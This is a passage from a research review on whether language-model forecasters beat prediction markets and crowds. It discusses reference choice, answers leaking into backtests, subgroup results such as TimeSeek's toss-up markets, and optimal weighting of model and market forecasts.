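Under this proposal, a system can still beat one crowd by copying a better one. For example, it could outscore the Metaculus community by repeating prices from Polymarket. The gain would be real for someone who only follows Metaculus, but they could have got it by checking Polymarket themselves. The reference should therefore be the best up-to-date forecast that is easily available.

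### A reference of the same date

On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, the market's Brier score was 0.0843 with the ten-day-old price and 0.0767 with the due-date price. The difference of 0.0076 is three times the edge in the worked example. A system that just looks up the current price will therefore beat the ten-day-old price by a wide margin without doing any forecasting.

A comparison can also make AI look worse than it is if the reference forecaster had later information. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about resolved Manifold questions without letting them search the web. On the main set of 208 questions, the average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, while the final market price scored 0.098. But the final price reflected news that the models could not have seen. Douven therefore also used the price from August 2025, the latest training cutoff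 among the models. The models' Brier score was then 2.0 times the market's instead of 2.7 times, so the mismatch in dates accounted for about a fifth of the original gap.

A reference can also be too weak to support a claim of outperformance. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models on Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025. The models' Brier scores were 0.024 to 0.033 better than those of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes". This margin isn't comparable to the superforecasters' estimated edge over the market, which is smaller, because a constant forecast ignores what each question is about. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices.

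### Leaked outcomes

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Because this is slow, many researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, the papers that claim language models beat superforecasters rely on backtests.

Even a small leak can produce an impressive edge. If a model otherwise matches a market whose Brier score is 0.077 but has access to leaked answers for some questions, it beats the market by about 0.077 on each of those. Leaked answers to 3.3% of the questions are enough for an overall edge of 0.0025. A larger sample doesn't help, because the leak continues and the false edge becomes more statistically significant.

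Training data is the most obvious source of leaks. News from after the forecast date about related events can cause a leak even if the model never saw the question itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the leak by comparing a model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on material from after that date. Researchers usually can't run this comparison because the second model doesn't exist, so they use questions that resolved after the model's stated training cutoff.

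Douven's results show how much leakage can matter. On the main set, where many questions resolved before the newer models' cutoffs, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of ten large commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was only 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Differences between the questions in the two sets could also have narrowed the gap, but it was still only 13% on the 48 later questions that came from the main set.

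Stated cutoffs are not fully reliable, because companies may add newer material in later stages of training. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, to give the date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November. They acknowledge that the model could have guessed it, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a strict limit on how recent its information can be, as long as the company does not later add news to the model's standing instructions.

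Search is harder to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each and found pervasive leakage, partly because websites update pages without changing their publication dates. Paleka and colleagues also found a leak that checking individual pages would not catch. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. Even if the article was written before 2020 and never changed, returning it could leak later information, because a search engine would hardly have connected it with that date before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

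The choice of questions can give away answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researcher already has an answer, it must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away. A model can use this only if it infers that it is in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues showed that such flaws could have inflated published results, but had no proof that they did.

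Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) try to meet several of these conditions at once in *Hindcast*. They replay resolved Polymarket questions, let the model search only a fixed archive of Reddit posts from before a chosen date, and compare its forecast with the market's price on that date. The archive prevents leaks through updated pages. It also puts the model at a disadvantage, since the traders who set the price could read much more than Reddit.

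### A claim to beat the crowd

Kevin Murphy's (2026) backtest in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* is a good test case for the conditions. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step it updates a probability and a short written summary of the evidence for and against. It then combines the results of five separate runs. On 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025, BLF scored 3.4 Brier Index points higher than a baseline that uses no language model (p < 0.01). None of the three outside systems in the comparison was significantly better than this baseline overall.

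The baseline uses a crowd forecast, the market price, for only the 200 market questions. For the 200 dataset questions, it uses a historical frequency, such as 58% for every question about a share price. BLF had a highly significant lead of 4.5 points on the dataset questions, but its 2.3-point lead on the market questions was not significant. On the dataset questions, then, BLF beat a weak reference, and a language model was only partly responsible, because BLF uses a simple statistical method instead for one of the five data sources.

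On the market questions, BLF was 0.1 points behind the market price in the October round and 5.1 points ahead in November, but neither difference is significant. The overall result is significant, but less secure than its p-value suggests. Murphy's test treated 791 outcomes as independent, although they came from 355 distinct questions, some of which ask about the same data series after 7, 30 and 90 days. The tests also did not correct for multiple comparisons, as Murphy notes.

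The test of BLF guards well against copying, because BLF sees the market price and the baseline gets full credit for that price, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. But the baseline uses the price from when ForecastBench created the question, while BLF can look up the price history on Polymarket and Manifold until the forecast is due. BLF leads on market questions by about 0.008 on the Brier score, almost exactly the gain Dominus found from prices ten days newer. That match may be a coincidence, because Murphy's questions were easier than the full pool, and Murphy found no sign that the price-history tool improved on web search alone. Comparing BLF with the due-date price would settle whether its lead comes from newer prices.

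Murphy took more care than most to prevent leaks, and chose the language models by their stated cutoffs rather than their release dates. BLF filters its searches by date, has a second model check the results, and blocks websites that might show the answer. In an audit of the October round, another AI model flagged only 1.5% of the remaining search results, though these affected 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search. BLF had no lead on market questions in that round, so the audit provides little evidence about November, when it did.

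The scoring also leaks information. Before comparing BLF with the baseline, Murphy recalibrated BLF's forecasts using the outcomes of the other questions in the same test, with a separate adjustment for each source. For example, all ten questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved "no", and BLF's adjusted forecasts could reflect that pattern while the baseline's could not. This favors BLF, but the effect is probably small because Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibration.

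Murphy says that the backtest does not establish how BLF would perform live. Assuming the spread implied by the superforecasters' results, confirming a lead of 0.008 would take about 520 independent market questions. In the two rounds that Murphy used, about 100 of the 250 market questions per round had resolved after five months, so a live test would need five or six rounds of ForecastBench, with the market price recorded when each forecast is made.

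## The kinds of question on which models beat the reference

A model that trails the market overall can still have a local advantage on some kind of question k, such as "markets priced between 40% and 60%". With f for the model's forecast, g for the reference's and y for the outcome, this means that the model's expected Brier score on those questions is lower than the reference's:

E[(g − y)² | k] − E[(f − y)² | k] > 0.

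Anyone who sorts questions into kinds may use only information available when the forecast is due, such as the price, the subject, the time left or the articles a search returns.

### A selective forecaster from 2024

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system that searched news archives and averaged six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4. Its Brier score on 914 test questions from five forecasting platforms was 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. The researchers then asked whether the system would beat the crowd if it could choose when to forecast.

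The system's strengths were identified on a separate validation set of 840 questions, all resolved before June 2023, and the findings were then applied to the test questions, which all opened later. On the validation set, the system was far ahead of the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, scoring 0.199 against 0.246. On test questions in the same range, it scored 0.238 against 0.240.

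The lead shrank from 0.047 to 0.002. Some shrinkage is normal, because a condition chosen for its good results has usually benefited from luck. Leakage may explain some of the rest, since the validation questions were old enough that GPT-4's training data could have included some of the outcomes.

The system did not lead under either of the other two conditions alone. It scored 0.186 against the crowd's 0.162 on the first three of five forecast dates, and 0.175 against 0.142 when its search found at least five relevant articles. When all three conditions held, as they did for 22% of the forecasts, it scored 0.240 against 0.247. Halawi and colleagues call this lead significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors. The usual threshold is about two, and they acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, because the calculation treats forecasts made over time as independent.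 Both scores are also close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% earns, so the system led only where neither it nor the crowd did much better than that constant forecast.

### TimeSeek

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten newer models on 150 Kalshi markets, thirty each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. Each market had at least $5,000 in trading, and the median was $35,000. Each model forecast every market at five points, from just after it opened to just before it closed, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models did not see the market price. The benchmark compares each forecast with the price at the same point by Brier skill score, which is positive when the model does better than the market.

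| Skill score with search | Just opened | 25% of life | 50% | 75% | Just before close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |
| Models ahead of the market | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

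Lee and colleagues also sorted the same forecasts by how close the price was to 50%. Seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was near 50%, and none did when it was within 30 points of 0% or 100%.

| Market price | Price observations | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 129 | +0.301 | +0.217 | 7 of 10 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | +0.074 | −0.001 | 2 of 10 |
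| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | −0.188 | −0.433 | 0 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | −0.692 | −1.069 | 0 |

The skill score in the bottom row makes the model's performance look worse than it is. A skill score divides the model's error by the market's, so when the market's error is tiny, a slightly larger model error can make the score very negative. If the model's error is 0.017 and the market's is 0.010, the skill score is 1 − 0.017/0.010, or −0.7, although the errors differ by only 0.007. If the market's error were 0.25, the same difference would give a skill score of about −0.03.

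Converting Claude's results into Brier scores gives a more useful comparison. On toss-ups the market's score should be close to 0.25, so a skill score of +0.301 means a gain of about 0.075 per forecast. If the near-certain prices are well calibrated and average five percentage points from certainty, the market's score on them is about 0.048, so a skill score of −0.692 means a loss of about 0.033 per forecast. That loss is less than half the gain on toss-ups, but the sample has twice as many near-certain prices as toss-ups.

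Part of the steady decline in skill scores down the table would also occur without any knowledge of the questions. Someone who answered 50% every time would score about zero on toss-ups and about −4.3 on near-certain markets. Only the positive scores at the top suggest that the models' forecasts contained information that the market's did not.

### Subjects, search and strong disagreement

Claude beat the market in sports (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163), and trailed it in science and technology (−0.154), politics (−0.379) and finance (−0.609). Kimi-k2.5 was the only other model ahead in sports, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were slightly ahead in macroeconomics. All ten models trailed in the other three subjects. The politics result is a little surprising, because Le found political contracts to be by far the worst calibrated on Kalshi, but poor calibration evidently doesn't always make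 a market easy for a model to beat.

Claude led in sports and macroeconomics only with search. Without it, its skill scores were about −0.36 in sports and −1.41 in macroeconomics. An advantage on one kind of question therefore depends on the whole system, including its sources, and may not carry over to the same model with a different search tool. Search raised every model's overall skill score, by 0.14 to 0.59, but it made results worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. In politics, it lowered the scores of seven of the ten models. GPT-5.2 was about level with the market in politics without search (−0.005) and far behind with it (−0.484).

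Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 of its 750 forecasts with search. On toss-ups it was closer to the outcome than the market in 80.9% of these cases, or 55 of 68. The rate was 65.4% in the next tier and 19.8%, or 16 of 81, on near-certain markets. (Lee and colleagues do not give a figure for the remaining 102.)

The 19.8% is low, but it is higher than the market prices implied. On a near-certain market, a forecast that far from the price does better only if the unlikely outcome happens, and the market gave that outcome less than a 10% chance. At those prices, Claude would be expected to win fewer than 9 times, and it won 16. Claude may have identified some real mispricing, but it moved so far from the price that its score was still much worse. The extra wins could also come from a few surprising markets, each counted at several dates.

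The value of a large disagreement with the market price also seems to depend on the model. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model was on the right side of that price. This rate fell steeply for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 as the gap between forecast and price widened, but stayed roughly flat for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why early prices might be easier to beat

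Lee and colleagues suggest that few people have traded when a market opens, so a model that searches the web can find public news that the price does not yet reflect. By the end, many traders have acted on that news and are watching for more, while the model has only what its last search returned. Tiwari and colleagues found that language models made larger corrections to the reference forecast in thin markets, which fits this explanation.

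Prices become more accurate late in a market's life. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 679 Polymarket contracts. In the better-informed three-quarters of them, the average error fell from about 0.03 a week before resolution to under 0.02 a day before. But heavy trading did not guarantee accuracy. Nineteen heavily traded contracts, with 22% of the money, had an average error of 0.55 a week before resolution, which is close to the error from making fully confident predictions and being wrong half the time.

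A new market can still be accurate. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that, at the end of the first hour of trading, markets on the next day's high temperature in seven cities had 10% less error than the best public forecast. The lead was about the same the next morning. Weather traders start with detailed forecasts that update all day, whereas people trading a new political contract may have little information. A market's age is probably a rough proxy for how much its traders know, though TimeSeek does not test this directly.

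### Chance, repeated markets and later news

The main objection to these results is that dividing the data in enough ways will produce a subgroup where the model wins. TimeSeek's breakdowns by date, price and subject contain 140 skill scores for the condition with search alone, none with a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive.

Earlier work shows that results from small subgroups can be misleading. Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd on only one of the five platforms, INFER, which supplied 4 of the 914 test questions. Its Brier score there was 0.247, against the crowd's 0.310. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, geopolitics was the best subject for Claude Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.102, and the worst for Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.229. Both models answered the same 34 questions. Either the model update turned geopolitics from a strength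 into a weakness, or 34 questions are too few to show which subjects a model is good at.

TimeSeek's toss-up result rests on more data, but it is unclear how much more, because its 129 observations include up to five forecasts on each market, all with the same outcome, and could come from as few as 26 markets. If a model typically moves 25 points away from a price of 50%, it gains about 0.19 when it moves in the right direction and loses about 0.31 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.25. With 129 independent observations, the standard error would be 0.022, and Claude's gain of 0.075 would be 3.4 standard errors from zero. If there were only 26 markets and repeated forecasts added no information, the standard error would be 0.049 and the gain only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Claude was also the best of ten models, so some of its gain is probably luck.

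The agreement among the seven models adds limited support because they all forecast the same markets, so a few surprising outcomes could have helped all of them at once. Results on other questions are better support. Halawi and colleagues had already found that their system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports something similar for markets about which words a company will use in an earnings call. In those markets, models that saw the price and evaluated it gave better-calibrated forecasts, particularly when the price was in the middle range.

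The models may also have had later information than the traders. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among their models, but half of the markets lasted 89 days or more. A market that opened in early September and resolved in early December would pass this filter. Training data up to October could include a month of news from after traders set that market's opening price. This would help the models most at the earliest dates, where they did best.

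Answers leaked through search would produce much the same pattern. TimeSeek relied on date filters to keep later pages out of the results, and such filters often fail. A leaked answer improves on a price of 50% by 0.25, but on a price of 97% on the correct outcome by less than 0.001. Leaks can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2's lead at the opening was larger without search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085).

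### Newer results with evidence saved in advance

Tao, Li and Fan (*ForecastGym*, 2026) removed both problems. Starting on September 14, 2026, they searched four services every two days for evidence on 150 open markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, and saved the results. After the markets resolved, they gave the saved evidence to four models released before the first search. When they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after resolution, with date filters on, the results came close to stating the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service.

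Every model trailed the market when given the saved evidence. On the last forecast before each event, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, and the market's was 0.176. Tao and colleagues found that the market was ahead however long before the event the forecasts were made. The benchmark left out any market priced below 10% or above 90% at selection, so near-certain questions were not the main reason for the market's lead.

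This weakens the case for an early advantage but doesn't refute it. All the markets in *ForecastGym* were due to close within 14 days, while a typical TimeSeek market had about three months left at the first forecast. Tao and colleagues also don't break down their results by how close the price was to 50%.

Their results by subject are more informative. On sports winners, point spreads and totals, which made up over half of the forecasts, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Halawi and colleagues' system also came close in sports, scoring 0.175 against the crowd's 0.171. In both cases the models roughly matched the reference but didn't beat it, perhaps partly because betting odds are widely published. *ForecastGym* hid search results that showed the question's own market price, but a bookmaker's odds on the same match would be a good substitute.

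Nearly all of the models' deficit came from other subjects, including album sales, review scores and awards. Much of the useful information about these was missing from the search results. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of 46,000 or less, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Search results were more helpful on a question about whether a review average would exceed 90. Reviews appeared online the day after release, and the models' forecasts rose sharply while the market stayed below 50%. Models might therefore have an advantage on questions that a newly published web page can nearly settle, and one can recognize such questions beforehand. But this is only one example so far, and Tao and colleagues chose it because it had the largest update in the right direction.

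The models did about as well as the market or slightly better on one large group, the 310 forecasts for which the search results pointed toward the eventual outcome. Three of the four models beat the market's score of 0.137, with scores of 0.120 to 0.133. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the four models, had sorted the evidence after being told the outcome. Someone making a live forecast can see which way the evidence points but cannot know whether that direction is right, so the result helps diagnose the models' errors but does not show a local advantage.

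High accuracy in a subject doesn't show that a model beats the reference there, because the subject may be easier for everyone. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports that the twelve models it tested did better on Metaculus questions about politics than on those about economics. The experts in the study also did better on politics, with a median Brier score of 0.017, compared with 0.031 on economics. These medians can't be compared directly with the models' averages, but they suggest that the political questions were easier.

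Some models from 2026 beat markets on average in at least one large dataset. Of 18 entries that Gu and colleagues tested on at least 600 Kalshi and Polymarket events each, five beat the market by a statistically significant 0.003 to 0.008 on a version of the Brier score. If none of the 18 had an edge, fewer than one would be expected to beat the market significantly by chance. The study's confidence intervals treat forecasts on the same event as related, which TimeSeek's point estimates do not. One of the five was Claude Sonnet 5, which did worst of the four models in *ForecastGym*. The two studies used different markets and evidence, so neither settles where Claude Sonnet 5 has an advantage, but together they show how much the answer can depend on the questions.

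### A test with the rule fixed in advance

Models might beat the reference on some kinds of question, and the evidence is strongest for markets priced near 50% and far from resolution. To test this properly, researchers would publish the rule before collecting any forecasts. The rule might cover all Kalshi markets priced between 40% and 60% with at least sixty days left, and specify one model, one prompt and one search tool. The model would make a single live forecast per market without seeing the price, and markets on the same event would count as one observation. The reference would be the market price at the minute of the forecast, corrected for any known miscalibration.

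The main result should be the average difference in Brier scores, with a confidence interval, because skill scores distort comparisons between groups. The researchers would also have to publish the result even if it was negative, and report results for any other subgroups separately, as ideas for the next test.

With a standard deviation of 0.25, a test needs about 90 independent markets to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.075. It needs about 350 if the true advantage is half that, and about 10,000 if it is only the 0.007 that Halawi and colleagues found with all three conditions. Advantages found by searching through subgroups tend to shrink in new data, so planning for 350 markets would be wiser than planning for 90.

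About 17% of the prices in TimeSeek were between 40% and 60%, so finding 350 such markets would mean screening roughly 2,000. Finding enough variety would be harder, because more than nine in ten of the 6,754 candidate markets that Tao and colleagues screened were about sports. A test with enough political and economic questions could easily take several months, and by then the model being tested would probably have a successor. Running the old and new models side by side on the remaining markets would show whether the old model's advantage persists in the new one.

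## Replacing the reference forecast and improving it

People can often combine the model's forecast with the reference instead of choosing between them. Looking only for questions on which the model beats the reference assumes they must choose. In the rate-cut example, someone who gives some weight to both the market's 70% and the model's 55% can settle on 67%. Tiwari and colleagues work out when such a compromise beats the reference alone, and by how much. Discarding every model that loses to the market may therefore throw away useful forecasts.

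### The best weight

As before, f is the model's forecast, g the reference's and y the outcome. Let d = f − g be their disagreement and e = g − y the reference's error. A mixture that gives the model a weight of w is

g + w(f − g) = g + wd.

A weight of 0 keeps the reference's forecast, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the model's. The mixture's error is e + wd, so its expected Brier score is

E[(e + wd)²] = E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²].

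The first term is the reference's own score. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, w*, and putting w* back into the formula gives the largest possible gain over the reference:

w* = −E[de] ÷ E[d²]

combination value = E[de]² ÷ E[d²].

E[de] is negative when the reference tends to be too low where the model is higher and too high where the model is lower. w* is roughly the share of the disagreement that is justified. If w* is 0.2 and the model is ten percentage points above the reference, the event happens about two points more often than the reference implies. If the model's disagreements are random, w* is zero even when they are large, and including the model does not improve the forecast.

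The replacement advantage is the score at w = 0 minus the score at w = 1, which equals E[d²](2w* − 1). The model alone therefore beats the reference only if the best weight, w*, is above 1/2, meaning that more than half of its disagreement is justified. The combination value is E[d²]w*², which is positive whenever w* is not zero.

Suppose the reference gives 70% on every question in a long series, while the model gives 90% on half of them and 50% on the other half. The event happens 75% of the time when the model gives 90%, and 65% of the time when it gives 50%. The model is right about the direction but moves twenty points from the reference when it should move five. E[de] is −0.01 and E[d²] is 0.04, so the best weight is 0.25 and the gain is 0.0025.

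| | Forecast where the event happens 75% of the time | Forecast where it happens 65% of the time | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| Model | 90% | 50% | 0.2300 |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.25 | 75% | 65% | 0.2075 |

The model has no local advantage in either half, because its forecast is off by fifteen points and the reference forecast by only five. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two would always pick the reference and gain nothing. The mixture improves on the reference because the model's forecast contains useful information, though in exaggerated form.

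Combination value can never be negative, because a weight of 0 is always available, but in practice the weight has to be estimated from past questions. An estimate that differs from w* adds E[d²] times the square of the difference to the expected loss. In the example, any weight between 0 and 0.5 improves on the reference, and any larger weight makes the forecast worse than the reference. Estimating the weight from n past questions adds about 0.21/n to the loss on average, so the estimated mixture can be expected to help only after more than 80 questions have resolved.

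### An experiment with four weak models

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved yes/no questions from nine sources. For questions from markets and crowds, the reference was the latest forecast on record at the time. For questions about data series, it was an average of simple statistical models, such as one that assumes no change. The four language models were two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Meta's Llama 3. They received the question, its date and its resolution criteria, but not the reference forecast, and they could not search the web. These were backtests, and every question's forecast date was at least 31 days after the models' stated training cutoffs.

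The weighting method goes through the questions in chronological order. For each one, it uses only earlier questions whose outcomes were already known on the forecast date. Until there are 150 of these, it returns the reference's forecast. After that, it finds the five weights (one for the reference and one for each model) that would have given the lowest average squared error on the past questions. The weights must add up to 1, and a small penalty discourages extreme values. About a fifth of the fitted weights were negative, which means the mixture moved away from those forecasts.

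The method then fits another set of weights to past questions from the same source and blends them with the global weights. If n questions from that source have resolved, the source's own weights make up n/(n + 50) of the blend, which is one-sixth after 10 questions, half after 50 and nine-tenths after 450. This "shrinkage" toward the global weights keeps sources with few questions, such as Wikipedia data with 61, from getting weights that mostly fit noise.

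The last step is to recalibrate the mixture. Suppose two people have independent pieces of evidence, each of which justifies moving from 50% to 70%. Someone with both pieces should forecast about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, trace the general point to Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that an average can need recalibration even when every forecast in it is well calibrated. Tiwari and colleagues' method compares its past mixtures with the outcomes and learns a curve that corrects the next mixture. It never recomputes an old mixture with weights learned later, since that would leak outcomes into the correction.

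The best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse than the recalibrated reference's 0.0757. The best mixture of the four models without the reference was 15% worse than the reference. The mixture of all four models and the reference scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the reference alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The absolute gain is 0.0025, about the same as removing a five-percentage-point error from every forecast.

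Recalibration doesn't explain this gain. When Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated the reference the same way as the mixture, the mixture was still about 3.1% better. The models had no information about recent news, so they probably helped through general knowledge, such as how rarely certain kinds of events happen. More flexible methods, including one that used decision trees to adapt the forecast to each question, did not score significantly better than the simple weights.

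### Gains by source

Using the same weights for every source would have gained only 1.9%. In theory, giving each source its own weight saves E[d²] times the squared difference between that source's best weight and the best common weight. For example, if the best weight is 0.4 for half of the questions and 0 for the rest, and E[d²] is 0.04 throughout, the best common weight is 0.2 and separate weights save 0.0016. In the experiment, separate weights saved 0.0011 (95% confidence interval 0.0003 to 0.0019).

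| Source | Questions | Recalibrated reference | Mixture | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.0004 (−0.0001 to 0.0009) |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 0.0037 (0.0024 to 0.0051) |
| ForecastBench crowd questions | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 0.0031 (0.0018 to 0.0044) |
| INFER | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 0.0048 (0.0028 to 0.0067) |
| FRED (economic data) | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 0.0079 (0.0031 to 0.0127) |
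| ACLED (conflict data) | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 | 0.0059 (−0.0006 to 0.0124) |
| Wikipedia | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.1365 | 0.0044 (−0.0011 to 0.0099) |
| DBnomics (weather) | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.1500 | 0.0001 (−0.0005 to 0.0008) |
| Yahoo Finance | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.0003 (−0.0002 to 0.0009) |

The gain on Polymarket, where people trade with real money, was under 1% and could easily be zero. On Manifold, where they mostly use play money, it was 5%, and on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform, it was nearly 7%. The near-zero gain on Yahoo Finance is unsurprising, because nobody predicts whether a share price will rise with much better than 50% accuracy.

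Tiwari and colleagues also sorted the market and crowd questions into four equal groups by participation, such as trading volume or the number of forecasters, relative to other questions from the same source. The models' combined weight averaged 0.202 in the group with the least participation, 0.149 and 0.083 in the next two, and 0.029 in the group with the most. If all four models had forecast 55% in the rate-cut example, a weight of 0.202 would have moved the market's 70% to 67.0%, and a weight of 0.029 would have moved it to 69.6%.

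This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. At any given time, the method gives all questions from the same source the same weights, regardless of how many people took part. Since each group contains the same mix of sources, the fall from 0.202 to 0.029 must come from differences in when the questions appeared. For example, participation may have grown while the fitted weights fell.

In a separate, more convincing test, Tiwari and colleagues fitted one weight for each participation group on the earliest 80% of its questions and tried it on the rest. The gain over the unadjusted reference fell steadily from 0.0020 in the group with the least participation to 0.0001 in the group with the most, where it was indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that a large crowd has already used most of the information a model has, though participation also correlates with other factors, such as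 news coverage of the event.

### Showing the model the reference

When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the reference's forecast, the models became more accurate but less useful to combine with it. Their Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, while the combination value fell by 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Their average disagreement with the reference fell from 12.6 points to 7.2.

Seeing the reference forecast must have changed where the models disagreed with it, as well as by how much, and made their remaining disagreement a poorer guide to the reference's errors. If every model had only halved its disagreement on every question, the best weight would have doubled and the combination value would have stayed the same. Instead, the combination value fell, and the weight dropped from 0.133 to 0.063.

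Whether to show the model the reference depends on how its forecast will be used. Someone who will use the forecast unchanged should usually show the model the market price. In Tao and colleagues' test, doing so improved Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by 0.018, though the model still scored 0.010 worse than the market. Someone who plans to combine the two forecasts has a good reason to get the model's forecast without showing it the price.

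### A locked test and older models

Tiwari and colleagues set aside 1,173 later questions, with forecast dates from February 26, 2026, to check their result. The mixture's gain on these questions was 0.0023, close to the 0.0025 in the main experiment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. Confirming a gain of that size would have required about 1,800 independent events, but these questions covered 947. The test is therefore inconclusive, and the similar estimate is only mildly reassuring.

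All four models were also well behind the best systems of late 2026, even apart from their lack of search. Their knowledge ended in June 2024 at the latest. Newer systems that read the news have more to contribute, but they also read much of what traders read, so their errors may overlap more with the market's. The 3.35% figure could therefore be too low or too high for current models.

### Stronger systems that can search

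The AIA Forecaster, built by AIA Labs at the hedge fund Bridgewater, is a better test of what search adds. Several copies of a language model research a question independently, and another copy looks for disagreements among them and searches further to resolve them. A final step pushes the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system on 322 actively traded markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts on five dates for each market, or 1,610 in total.

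The system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market. In theory, a weight of 0.33 and a deficit of 0.0152 imply a typical disagreement of about 21 points and a mixture score of 0.1057, close to the observed 0.106.

Alur and colleagues don't report a significance test for the mixture's gain, but their 95% confidence interval for the weight, 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero. However, the five forecasts on each market share one outcome, and they don't say whether the interval accounts for this. If the repeated forecasts added no information, the interval would be more than twice as wide and would include zero.

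The comparison also uses the unadjusted market price. Le found that prices for political contracts on Kalshi were too close to 50%. If the same is true on the unnamed platform, part of the gain may come from simple recalibration, because the AIA Forecaster is designed to push its forecasts away from 50%.

Leakage is the more serious concern, because this was a backtest with web search. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed later information, and removing the suspicious ones hardly changed the system's score on ForecastBench. On the 322 markets, however, they also tried gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, and it scored 0.1076, better than the market. They discarded that result after finding that 17% of its news queries had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. The main system used OpenAI's o3 instead but relied on the same kind of search, and a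 few leaked answers would look just like combination value.

On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market scored 0.097. Combining the system's forecast with the market price made the forecast slightly worse, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added no signal here. This is not very surprising, because the system had already seen the price. When the system forecast without seeing the price, it scored 0.085.

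*Forecasting Future Language* tried a simpler mixture on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 read the previous call's transcript, recent news and the market price a week before the call. *Forecasting Future Language* reports a Brier score of 0.1470 for the model, 0.1402 for the market, and 0.1392 for a mixture of 70% market and 30% model. The gain of 0.001 comes without a confidence interval. From the three scores, one can estimate that it is only about one standard error from zero, even if all 856 markets were independent. They came from just 70 earnings calls, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. (One of the researchers works at Kalshi, which has an interest in the subject but no obvious interest in this result.)

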